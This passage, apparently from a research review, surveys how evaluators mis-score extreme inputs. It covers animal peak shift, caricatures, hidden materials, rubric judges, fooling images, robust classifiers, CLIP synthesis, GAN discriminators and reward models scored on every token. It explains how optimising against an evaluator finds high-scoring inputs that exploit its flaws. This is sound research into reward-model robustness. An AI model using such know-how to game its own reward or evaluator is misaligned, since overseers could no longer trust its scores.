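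If the unrewarded colour is 590 nm, the curves hardly overlap and the peak moves by only half a nanometre. This fits an example in *Peak Shift, Prototypicality and Aesthetic Experience*, in which an animal rewarded for a tone of 1,000 Hz will show peak shift if the unrewarded tone is 950 Hz, but not if it is 500 Hz.

Hanson's pigeons shifted more when the two colours were closer together. Young chickens showed the opposite pattern in *Generalization of color by chickens*, shifting less after learning a fine distinction than after learning a coarse one. The two curves can produce either pattern, depending on their relative heights. With the heights above, moving the unrewarded colour from 560 to 555 nm reduces the shift from 4.8 to 3.8 nm. If the second curve is 0.8 times as high as the first, the same move increases the shift from 8.1 to 8.4 nm.

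The training does not show whether 545 nm was a true extreme. The pigeons would have been right to prefer shorter wavelengths if these had brought more food, but if only 550 nm brought food, they were giving their highest score to a worse colour.

### From bell curves to intensity

Two bell curves cannot explain every case, because their difference always falls back to zero far from the training examples. In experiments with sounds of different loudness, responses often go on rising. Ghirlanda and Enquist therefore describe a stimulus s by the activity it causes in each receptor of a sense organ, and rank stimuli by

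d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻,

where s⁺ is the rewarded stimulus, s⁻ the unrewarded one, and the dot means multiplying the activities receptor by receptor and adding up the products.

In an example with two receptors, the rewarded stimulus is s⁺ = (0.6, 0.4) and the unrewarded stimulus is s⁻ = (0.4, 0.6). The value of d is −0.04 for s⁻ and 0.04 for s⁺. It rises to 0.12 for (0.8, 0.2) and 0.20 for (1, 0), where the first receptor is fully active and the second is silent. The highest-ranked stimulus is therefore at the limit of what the receptors can register, as with a linear model that extends its last slope.

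In a 1975 experiment, rats behaved much as the formula predicts. Some were rewarded for responding to a noise of 78 decibels but not to one of 87, and others were rewarded for responding to 87 but not to 78. In both groups, the response increased from the unrewarded loudness towards the rewarded one.

Changing the wavelength of a light instead makes some receptors more active and others less, while the total stays about the same, so d reaches a maximum near the rewarded colour and then falls. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, found both patterns in a review of studies on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, animals respond most strongly to stimuli close to familiar ones, and not much more strongly than to the familiar ones themselves. When intensity changes, some new stimuli often get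 a considerably stronger response than familiar ones. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation.

### Networks with the same training

In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained multi-layer networks on the tasks that experimenters had given to animals, then tested them on new stimuli. The networks reproduced the peak shift and intensity effects seen in animals. In their *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, a simple network also reproduced how particular training and testing procedures change the size of the shift.

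*Neural network for female mate preference, trained by a genetic algorithm* (Kamo, 1998) describes a related model by Enquist and Arak, who trained networks to distinguish males of a bird's own species from males of other species. The trained networks favoured supernormal stimuli. Peak shift evidently does not require a brain, only a network that has learned a contrast between similar inputs. However, all these networks were small and their inputs simple, so they provide little evidence about how a large network treats an exaggerated photograph.

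### Caricatures in face recognition

A caricature is an obvious candidate for a true extreme because it exaggerates what distinguishes a person from everyone else. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) made caricatures from laser scans of 140 heads. They described each head by how its shape and colouring deviated from the average face, then scaled those deviations. Multiplying them all by 1.25 gives a caricature with an identity strength of 125%, while multiplying them by 0.25 gives a face close to the average. They made five strengths of each face and rendered each version from five viewpoints in two kinds of lighting, producing 7,000 images.

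The experiment tested two networks trained on ordinary photographs, A on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people and B on about 494,000 images of 10,575 people. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists is the evaluator's score for whether the images show the same person. The table gives the probability that a pair of images of one person scores higher than a pair showing two different people of the same gender.

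| Identity strength | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% (true face) | 125% (caricature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Network B | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Both networks recognised the caricatures. Network A already scored perfectly on the true faces, so it could not improve. For Network B, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell slightly, from 0.4% to 0.2%, mainly because images of different people became less similar as the faces became more distinctive. Images of the same person stayed about as similar on average, and varied less with lighting and viewpoint.

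When Hill and colleagues compared caricatures with the true faces of the same people, the network represented the two as nearly equivalent. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers the network produces for two images. It cannot exceed 1, which is the score an image gets when compared with itself. A caricature therefore cannot match a stored photograph better than the photograph matches itself, even if people consider the caricature the better likeness.

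An exaggeration of 25% is mild compared with a newspaper cartoon. The experiment also concerns whose face an image shows, not whether a caricature scores higher or lower than a portrait for being a face.

### Hiding the best materials

Materials data sets already contain a few exceptional compounds, so researchers don't need to construct extreme examples. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) describes a study of extraordinary materials in which Kauwe and colleagues removed the top 1% of compounds for a given property, trained models on the other 99%, and examined how the models handled the hidden compounds. The property had already been measured or calculated for every hidden compound, so each was known to be extreme.

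Such a test can check whether an evaluator ranks extreme examples correctly and whether it predicts their values accurately, and an evaluator may do only one of these. Suppose the best compound in the training data has a value of 10 and a hidden one has a value of 20. A model that predicts 11 for the hidden compound and at most 10 for all others is wrong by 9, but it ranks the hidden compound first. A model that predicts 9 for it is wrong by 11, which is only slightly worse, but ranks it below several ordinary compounds. The correct ranking is enough for best-of-n, but tilting also requires accurate values.

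*Learning physical descriptors for materials science by compressed sensing* (2016) describes a linear model that ranked extreme examples correctly but got their values wrong. The model used a few selected features to predict the stability of compounds in the zinc-blende structure, the arrangement of atoms found in diamond. The researchers removed the two most stable examples, diamond and boron nitride, and trained the model on the rest. Its errors for the two were very large, 1.2 and 0.34 electronvolts, but it still ranked them as the most stable. In another test, they removed all four compounds containing carbon from the training data. The model still correctly predicted that carbon would form this structure and preserved the relative sizes of the stabilities.

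Two hidden compounds are too few to show that the order usually survives. The model was also linear, which helps it continue a trend. A network that keeps its predictions near the training values, like the end-to-end one in Sugiura and Mizoguchi's study, can also lose the order if its usual errors are larger than the remaining differences between its predictions.

Segal and colleagues tried to improve predictions beyond the known values with a method called Bilinear Transduction. The model learns how a property changes with the difference between two materials, rather than predicting the property directly from a new material. With the eleven training examples, where x runs from 0 to 10 and y = x, an input of 20 is unfamiliar, but it differs from the training example at 10 by the same amount as 10 differs from 0. The model has learned that this difference adds 10 to y, so it predicts 10 +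 10 = 20.

Segal and colleagues found that, for materials and molecules, the method's predictions of the hidden values were distributed more like the true values than other methods' predictions were. The method assumes that a change will have the same effect it had in earlier examples, so it would wrongly predict extreme growth from high doses of a fertiliser that poisons plants at those doses.

### Excellent answers and merely good ones

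An evaluator of text faces a similar problem when answers become better than most of its examples. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria for answers to a particular question. A language model checks each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. A rubric can't rank two answers that meet the same criteria.

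One example from Zhang and colleagues is a medical question whose correct answer is a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two answers by a strong model named the clot, and both scored 18 out of 20. The researchers gave the pair to GPT-4.1, which had written the rubric, and asked it to find differences and improve the criteria. Among other things, the new rubric required an answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27, which singled out an extreme answer that the first rubric had missed.

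To measure how common this is, they compared pairs of answers to 1,000 questions at two levels of quality. The better pairs came from Qwen3-8B, a model trained to answer questions, and the poorer ones from its base version, which won only 4 to 11% of direct comparisons with it. GPT-4.1, the reference judge, chose the better answer in each pair. The table shows how often the rubric scores matched its choices.

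| Rubric | Pairs of better answers | Pairs of poorer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Improved with one pair from a good model | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Improved with one pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Improved with four pairs from a stronger model | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Improved with four pairs from 16 strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

All the rubrics did much worse on the better answers. Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, so the figures below 50% do not mean that the rubrics usually scored the worse answer higher. If 30% of the better pairs had tied, the first rubric would have been right about 58% of the time on the rest. Part of the gap may also come from the judge, GPT-4.1, because it too has more trouble telling two good answers apart. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so a panel of doctors might agree with them less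 often.

When a developer trains a language model against an evaluator's score, the evaluator's mistakes matter most among the best answers. Zhang and colleagues show this with the tilting formula, for the case in which the true quality and the scores of the starting model's answers are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tilted model then weights an answer with score u in proportion to exp(u/β). With β = 0.1 and a perfect evaluator, it gives a better answer than the starting model 90.0% of the time. This falls to 89.8% if the evaluator reverses the order of the worse half of all answers, and to 59.5% if it reverses the order of the better half.

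Adding excellent answers to the training data did not work well for an ordinary reward model. On medical questions, a language model trained against such a reward model won 26.8% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B when the reward model had learned from the base model's own answers, and 22.4% when it had learned from a much stronger model's answers. Using both kinds of answers raised the figure to 30.7%, but left the result on a separate medical benchmark unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that the judge favours. They used about 5,000 questions, and note that other researchers have succeeded with up to 20 million examples.

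### Easy training problems and hard test problems

Mathematical answers can be checked more reliably, since each is either correct or not. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained evaluators on competition problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them to choose between solutions to problems up to level 5. The harder problems fall outside the training range, but the correctness of their solutions does not, because a correct solution to a hard problem is no more correct than one to an easy problem. This makes the test milder than withholding the best materials from training.

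The evaluators still helped on the hard problems. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and compared majority voting, which picks the most common answer, with weighted voting, which counts each solution in proportion to the evaluator's score. Weighted voting was consistently more accurate, and its advantage was larger on the harder problems.

They repeated the experiment with programming tasks. The evaluator learned only from introductory tasks and then picked the best of several programs. The table shows the share of tasks that a 34-billion-parameter model solved completely.

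| Programs to choose from | Introductory | Interview level | Competition level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 24% | 8.7% | 1% |
| 16 | 30% | 10.7% | 3% |

There were 100 competition tasks, so the last column is based on three solved tasks. An evaluator can also produce this kind of gain without scoring accurately. If 2 of 16 programs are correct, a random choice succeeds 12.5% of the time. An evaluator that ranks a correct program first in a third of such cases nearly triples that rate, although it gives a faulty program the highest score in the other two thirds.

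When Sun and colleagues used an evaluator as the reward in training, the benefit for hard problems was small. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 28.2% of the easy problems and 12.2% of the hard ones. Training on easy problems alone, with rewards for correct final answers and no learned evaluator, raised these rates to 42.0% and 14.1%. Adding the evaluator and the hard problems raised them to 45.4% and 14.9%. The increase from 14.1% to 14.9% is about two more hard problems solved out of some 260.

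### How common missed extremes are

These experiments suggest that wrong values are more common than wrong rankings. Models often fail to predict values beyond the training range, but diamond stayed at the top of its ranking even though its predicted value was off by 1.2 electronvolts. Rankings seem most at risk when the score has a ceiling or the candidates are all good. The rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* failed to pick the better of two good answers in at least half of the pairs, counting ties as failures. The experiments do not give a general rate of missed extremes, because each experimenter chose the property, the evaluator and the size of the exaggeration.

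Most of the extremes were also modest. The caricatures were 25% stronger than the true faces, and the hidden compounds were the best of those already known. Success with these examples does not guarantee success with more extreme ones, as the gulls' response to the white egg suggests.

An evaluator that scores all 100 built extremes correctly could still have a true failure rate of about 3% on extremes of the same kind. The result would be even weaker evidence about inputs that nobody thought to build, such as those with a rare flaw that only a large search would find.

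## Experiments that search for the image a classifier scores highest

In a 2009 technical report, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described gradient ascent on the pixels of an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used it in 2013 to produce images of what a classifier had learned about each class. They penalised large pixel values, and their images contained recognisable parts such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, sometimes repeated all over the picture. They wanted images that people could recognise, and did not report the classifier's confidence in them.

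### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that two networks would classify with high confidence. LeNet, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, misclassified 0.94% of new digits. AlexNet, trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, gave a wrong top prediction for 42.6% of new photographs.

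Most of their searches imitated evolution, which needs no gradients. A program kept the best image found so far for every class. In each round it picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. The altered image replaced the current best image for any class in which the network gave it higher confidence. An image first kept for one class could therefore lead to the best image for another.

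The experiments stored images in two ways. With the direct encoding, an image was a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a digit and three for each pixel of a colour picture. The search began with random noise and changed some of the numbers independently. With the indirect encoding, an image was a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position. A single change to this network can affect the whole picture, so these images tend to have symmetries and repeated patterns. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet often gave those pictures a fitting label.

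| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images looked like static or abstract arrangements of strokes, although Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images and the indirect encoding could have produced them. People would not have recognised most of the images produced for AlexNet, but the network's median confidence in them was 88.11%, similar to its confidence in natural photographs.

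The 21.59% in the third row is probably low more because the search was weak than because the network rarely gives high confidence. Even this search found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet photograph with a little noise, they got mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty like Simonyan's made the images easier to recognise and lowered the confidence slightly.

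The evolved images contain recognisable features of their target classes. Those for "1" tend to contain vertical bars, and those for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. One "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, a "baseball" has red stitching on white, and a "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Many images repeat one element. When the researchers erased some of the copies by hand, the confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had added to the score. They infer that such networks learn the small and medium-sized features of objects more than their overall structure.

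The network was hardest to fool on cats and dogs. ImageNet contains many breeds, so the network had more pictures of these animals to learn from. It may also be difficult to find an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel and low for the others, as high softmax confidence requires. If this second explanation is right, a search on the raw scores, before the softmax, would have had less trouble.

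Many fooling images work on more than one network. Nguyen and colleagues took images evolved on one ImageNet network and tested them on a second, which differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave 64% of them the same label, though only about 6% got at least 99% confidence from both. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to 17 to 21% of the images, far above the 0.1% expected from random labels. Averaging the confidences of three networks did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 classes.

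### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding fooling images from the indirect encoding to the training data as a separate class. For the digits, they added 6,000 fooling images as an eleventh class, trained a new network and searched again. Evolution found new unrecognisable images with a median confidence of 97.42%. They then added 1,000 of the new images, and repeated the cycle until they had trained fifteen networks. Median confidence varied between 72.52% and 99.97% across the retrained networks, with no lasting decline. It was 99.15% for the last network, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training data.

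The same remedy helped much more on ImageNet. Adding a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence that evolution reached from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that pictures drawn by a formula are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. They also tested the new network on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the drawing style, so it rejected good drawings along with meaningless ones. A search that draws in another style might still succeed, because the new class contained no images in that style.

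### Why the optimum can look like noise

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is the same as Fleuret's: classifiers learn to tell classes apart, not what makes an image realistic. A short calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose the probability of an image x within class k is r(x) · g_k(x). Here r(x) is how realistic the image is in general, with smooth surfaces and consistent lighting, and g_k(x) is how typical its features are of class k. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the confidence as

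p(k|x) = r(x)·g_k(x) / Σ_j r(x)·g_j(x) = g_k(x) / Σ_j g_j(x).

The realism r(x) cancels out of the confidence. With two classes, starfish and baseball, a photograph whose features are 99 times as typical of starfish as of baseballs gets a starfish confidence of 99%. A repeating orange pattern on blue may be 10²⁰ times less realistic, but if its features are 9,999 times as typical of starfish as of baseballs, it gets 99.99%. Both confidences are correct, and a search for the highest one returns the pattern. A classifier can therefore have false extremes even if it never confuses the two classes.

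Trained networks also make errors of their own. Photographs of a class fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, but a network may assign a much larger region to that class. The theorem on ReLU networks shows how confidence can approach 100% far out in such a region. Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a model of how common each image is to discount the confidence, but in 2015 no such model worked well at ImageNet's scale.

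Unrealistic images can score as high as photographs or higher, but recognisable images with very high scores may exist too. Later experiments found such images by changing either the evaluator or the search, so the result does not have to be noisy.

### Classifiers trained against small perturbations

A change too small for people to notice can make an ordinary classifier label a lion as a library. Adversarial training reduces this weakness. Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss L(x, y), which measures the network's error on an image x with the label y. Adversarial training minimises the average of

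max L(x + δ, y),

where the maximum is over all changes δ up to a chosen size. For each training image, a short gradient search finds a harmful change, and the network then learns from the altered image with its correct label.

Suppose zebra photographs differ from horse photographs in their stripes and in a faint pixel pattern. Removing the stripes takes a large change to the image, but a tiny change can add or remove the pattern. During adversarial training, the pattern appears with the wrong label about as easily as with the right one, so the network stops relying on it, and a later search for the highest zebra score has to add stripes.

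Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran gradient ascent on classifiers trained in this way, without a generator or any penalty designed for images. To get varied results, they started each search from a random image with the same average colours and pixel correlations as photographs of the class. They also limited how far the search could move from that image. The resulting images were recognisable, and the researchers showed randomly chosen examples rather than the best ones. The classifier used for the ImageNet pictures labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for AlexNet, so accuracy on ordinary photographs is evidently a poor predictor of what a classifier's highest-scoring images look like.

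How highly the pictures rate depends on the measure used. One common measure, the Inception Score, uses another trained classifier and is high when that classifier assigns each picture to a class with high probability and the pictures cover many classes. Another, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the pictures' features with those of real photographs, and lower is better.

| ImageNet pictures | Inception Score | Fréchet Inception Distance |
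|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN, a network trained to generate images | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Optimised against the robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |

The optimised pictures beat BigGAN on the first measure, the Inception Score, but do much worse on the second. Santurkar and colleagues say this is because their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. Such images often mislead other classifiers too, including the one that computes the Inception Score. The second measure is probably fairer here.

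The search had no learned prior, so most of the improvement must come from the evaluator, although the class-specific starting images may have helped. But robust training does not guarantee that the highest-scoring image will be good. If a task is too simple, a classifier can solve it from the background without learning much about the object. Santurkar and colleagues saw this in some robust classifiers trained only on horses and zebras. A classifier that only separates faces from other pictures might have the same problem if the face photographs in its training data differ from the other pictures in some simple way.

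### Optimised images shown to people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether images optimised against robust classifiers also change what people see. They used four versions of the same network to compute changes to photographs of nine kinds of animal. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training against changes of size 1, 3 or 10.

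The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values, which lie between 0 and 1. An all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart, and two typical photographs are about 130 apart. Most of the results concern changes of size 30, which would alter every value by about 8% of its range if spread evenly. Studies of attacks on classifiers typically allow a size of 3 or less, according to Gaziv and colleagues.

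The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal names. The table shows the effect of changes of size 30.

| Change to the photograph | What people answered |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% errors |
| Random noise | 13.4% errors |
| Away from the right animal, ordinary network | Hardly affected |
| Away from the right animal, network trained at size 3 | About 90% no longer named the original animal |
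| Towards a chosen animal, network trained at size 3 or 10 | About 60% named the chosen animal (chance: 11%) |
| Blending with a photograph of the chosen animal | No effect |

The noise figures come from the supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, and differ by less than their margins of error. A random change of this size therefore does little to mislead people, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. The supplement also reports that images with changes of size 20 misled people about as often when shown for 800 milliseconds, which rules out the short viewing time as the explanation.

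This is strong evidence that the evaluator is partly at fault when the search produces results that mean nothing to people. All four networks had the same design, and the researchers used the same search with the same size limits on each, so only the training can explain why some results were meaningful and others weren't. The agreement between people and robust networks is still incomplete, since people needed a change about twice as large to be misled as often as a second robust network.

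The experiment provides less evidence about true extremes, because the optimised images were weaker examples of the chosen animals than ordinary photographs. People named unaltered photographs correctly about 88% of the time, but named the chosen animal in only about 60% of the optimised images. This is unsurprising, because each search had to stay close to a picture of a different animal. Searches that started from random noise raised the figure to 70%, but for some animals the images often looked unconvincing.

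A choice between nine names also has the same drawback as a classifier's confidence. An image only has to look more like a dog than like the other eight animals, so even a rate of 100% would not show that it looks very much like a dog. To test that, the experimenter would have to ask people which of two images looks more like a dog, and include real photographs among them. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), a later study, concerns the activity of neurons rather than people's answers.

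### Changing how the search draws an image

Obtaining natural-looking pictures may not require retraining the evaluator. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained them from CLIP, a widely used model without adversarial training. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity between the list for an image and the list for a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". CLIP therefore evaluates how well a picture fits a text, but it is not a classifier with fixed classes.

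Fort and Whitaker changed the parameterisation, that is, the set of numbers that the search adjusts. In place of the pixels, their search adjusts a stack of pictures at different resolutions, from a single colour (1 × 1) up to full size (224 × 224). It enlarges them all to full size and adds them up:

image = ½ + ½ · tanh(sum of all enlarged pictures).

The tanh function keeps every value between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then changes all the resolutions at once.

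Building the image from pictures at several resolutions favours large shapes over fine noise. Suppose the gradient at every pixel consists of a shared part of 0.02 and a random part of about 1 that differs from pixel to pixel. Plain gradient ascent changes each pixel in proportion to its own gradient, so it adds mostly noise. The gradient for the 1 × 1 picture is the sum over all 50,176 pixels. The shared parts add up to about 1,000, while the random parts largely cancel and leave about 224. One step on the 1 × 1 picture therefore brightens the whole image by far more than the same step on the full-size picture changes any single pixel. The middle resolutions do the same for regions of the image. This explains at least part of the effect, but Fort and Whitaker say that they have no complete theory of why the noise patterns don't appear.

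They also used some supporting measures. At each step, the search averages over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise, and over three CLIP models. A comparison of three settings shows that these measures are not enough:

- Optimising the pixels directly produced a noise-like pattern.
- Random copies and several models gave the pattern some structure, but no coherent picture.
- Adding the stack of resolutions produced a natural-looking image.

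Fort and Whitaker judged the pictures by eye, without a panel of raters, and by a statistical test. In natural photographs, the energy at spatial frequency f is proportional to 1/f², so fine detail carries less energy than coarse structure. Fort and Whitaker's pictures follow the same law.

The evaluator stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the search. Every noise pattern keeps its earlier score, and the stack can still represent practically any image because it includes a full-size picture. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a given text as a mixture of interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns. The new parameterisation makes the interpretable ones easier to reach in 100 steps, but a longer or different search could still end in noise if the noise scores higher.

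Even the improved search could get a high score by writing "volcano" instead of drawing one, because CLIP tends to score an image highly when it contains the words of the description. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted a fraction of the image's score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They did the same with the score for "multiple exposure" to stop the search from combining several pictures in one image. Both corrections require somebody to notice the problem first. Some CLIP models also produced much worse pictures than others, for no obvious reason.

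### Searches restricted to realistic images

Using a generator as a prior restricts the search much more. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), the search adjusts only the generator's input numbers. The resulting pictures look realistic, but according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, they lack variety and resemble the nine real photographs that score highest for the class. Such a search stays close to ordinary examples, so it is unlikely to find either a true or a false extreme.

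*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates photorealistic faces, to search for the faces that most strongly activate individual units of a face-attribute classifier. One setting controls the balance between a strong activation and a typical face. The result was bound to be a face because StyleGAN2 generates almost nothing else here.

The restriction does less harm when the question is how faces differ from one another. In *Deep Models of Superficial Face Judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) altered photorealistic faces along perceived traits such as trustworthiness. The target property is an impression, so people are the right judges by definition. A computed face that people find more trustworthy than any photograph is a true extreme of that property, even though no real person has that face.

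### The highest score of a face discriminator

A generator of faces usually comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator draws images, and the discriminator scores how likely each image is to be a real photograph. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes the training as a contest in which the generator raises the score of its images while the discriminator learns to detect unrealistic ones. In effect, the discriminator is retrained on fooling images continuously, whereas Nguyen and colleagues did fifteen rounds of retraining. The discriminator stops learning when training ends, and one could then search for the image it scores highest.

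Nobody seems to have published the image that a face discriminator scores highest, although an artist or hobbyist may have made one. The closest case is *Discriminator Synthesis* (Porres, 2021), an art project that applies gradient ascent to StyleGAN2 discriminators, including some trained on face photographs. Porres raised the activity of intermediate layers rather than the final realness score. He mostly started from a photograph of a face, and found that the last layers before the final score added little of interest. He also expected that the network's criteria for real and fake would not match features that make sense to people.

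According to Porres, *Amplifying The Uncanny* (2020) used a fixed discriminator to generate images that it scores as fake. An earlier artwork by Robbie Barrat used a discriminator to arrange the tiles of a nude portrait.

There is reason to doubt that the missing image would be the most face-like one. The best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x)),

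where the two terms are how common x is among photographs and among the generator's images. A portrait that the generator imitates perfectly scores 50%. If some unusual detail is 999 times as common in photographs as in generated images, say a hand covering the mouth, a portrait with that detail scores 99.9%. The score is highest where the generator fails most. Late in training, moreover, both kinds of image nearly always show a face, so being a face cancels out of the ratio just as realism cancels out of a classifier's confidence. For images unlike either kind, such as noise, the formula hardly constrains a trained network, and a search could end there too.

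### Faces on which models disagree

Another way to find an evaluator's errors is to search for inputs that different models score differently. When two models give contradictory scores, at least one must be wrong, and people can judge which. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this for face similarity in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They compared six networks of the same design trained on different tasks, such as identifying people in photographs, classifying objects, or working out the shape and lighting of a computer-generated face.

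The researchers assembled some sets of face pairs at random and optimised others so that the six networks disagreed about which pairs were more alike. Each of the 864 participants saw six pairs at a time and arranged them from "same person" to most different. The researchers measured how well each network's ranking of the pairs matched each person's.

On random pairs of computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six networks matched people's rankings about equally well, and no two differed significantly. On the optimised pairs, two networks trained on artificial faces, one to identify people and the other to reconstruct their pictures, did clearly worse than the rest. The effect was larger when the heads also faced in different directions. In that condition, the gap between the network that worked out shape and lighting and the one that reconstructed artificial faces was 0.07 on random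 pairs and 0.31 on optimised ones, on a scale derived from the correlation with people's rankings.

No network was best on every test. Three performed best overall, with no statistically significant difference between them: one that estimated shape and lighting, one trained to identify people in real photographs, and one trained to classify objects. The network trained to identify people did best on photorealistic faces. For computer-generated faces seen from the front, even the best network predicted a person's ranking less well than other people's rankings did, and this gap was larger for the optimised pairs.

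The study is about how alike two faces look, so it doesn't show which image any of the networks would score as most face-like. The method could be used to study that too, but it searches for images on which the models disagree, so it would miss an image that all of them overrate. Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers often overrated the same images.

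## Experiments that search for the text a reward model scores highest

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns one number. To build one, developers usually take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it on pairs of answers to the same question. In each pair, people have marked the answer they prefer. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other r₂, the model's predicted probability of that preference is

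1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The loss is 0.127 when the preferred answer leads by 2, 0.0067 when it leads by 5 and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the raw score has no natural ceiling.

### Every possible one-word answer

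When answers are very short, a search can score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text a language model reads, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a fragment of computer code. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

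Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, in January 2025. The tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each model's scores for the tokens that all ten share.

| Reward model | Base model | Parameters (billions) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
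| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 | 27 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27 | −30.4 | 3.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 8 | −18.7 | 2.4 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 16.6 | 3.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8 | −14.2 | 0.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 | 3 | −6.8 | 1.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Llama 3 | 8 | 0.03 | Below 0.04 |
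| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 | 2 | −5.3 | 1.4 |

The models' scales differ so much that a score of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing which model gave it, so rankings are easier to compare. The two smallest models come from the same developer, and both gave their highest scores to sensible answers. GRM-Gemma2-2B ranked variants of "love" in most of the top places, followed by words such as "wonder", "hope" and "joy". GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored "freedom" highest, with "love", "life" and "opportunity" a little lower.

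The lowest scores were less sensible. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to insults, slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" second-lowest of all its tokens. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data.

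Changing "greatest" to "best" had little effect on the scores. Asking for the worst thing ever raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but did not fully reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored low for both questions, and a few scored high for both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). Most of the models gave higher scores to more common words for all three questions.

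### Disagreements between models, and with people

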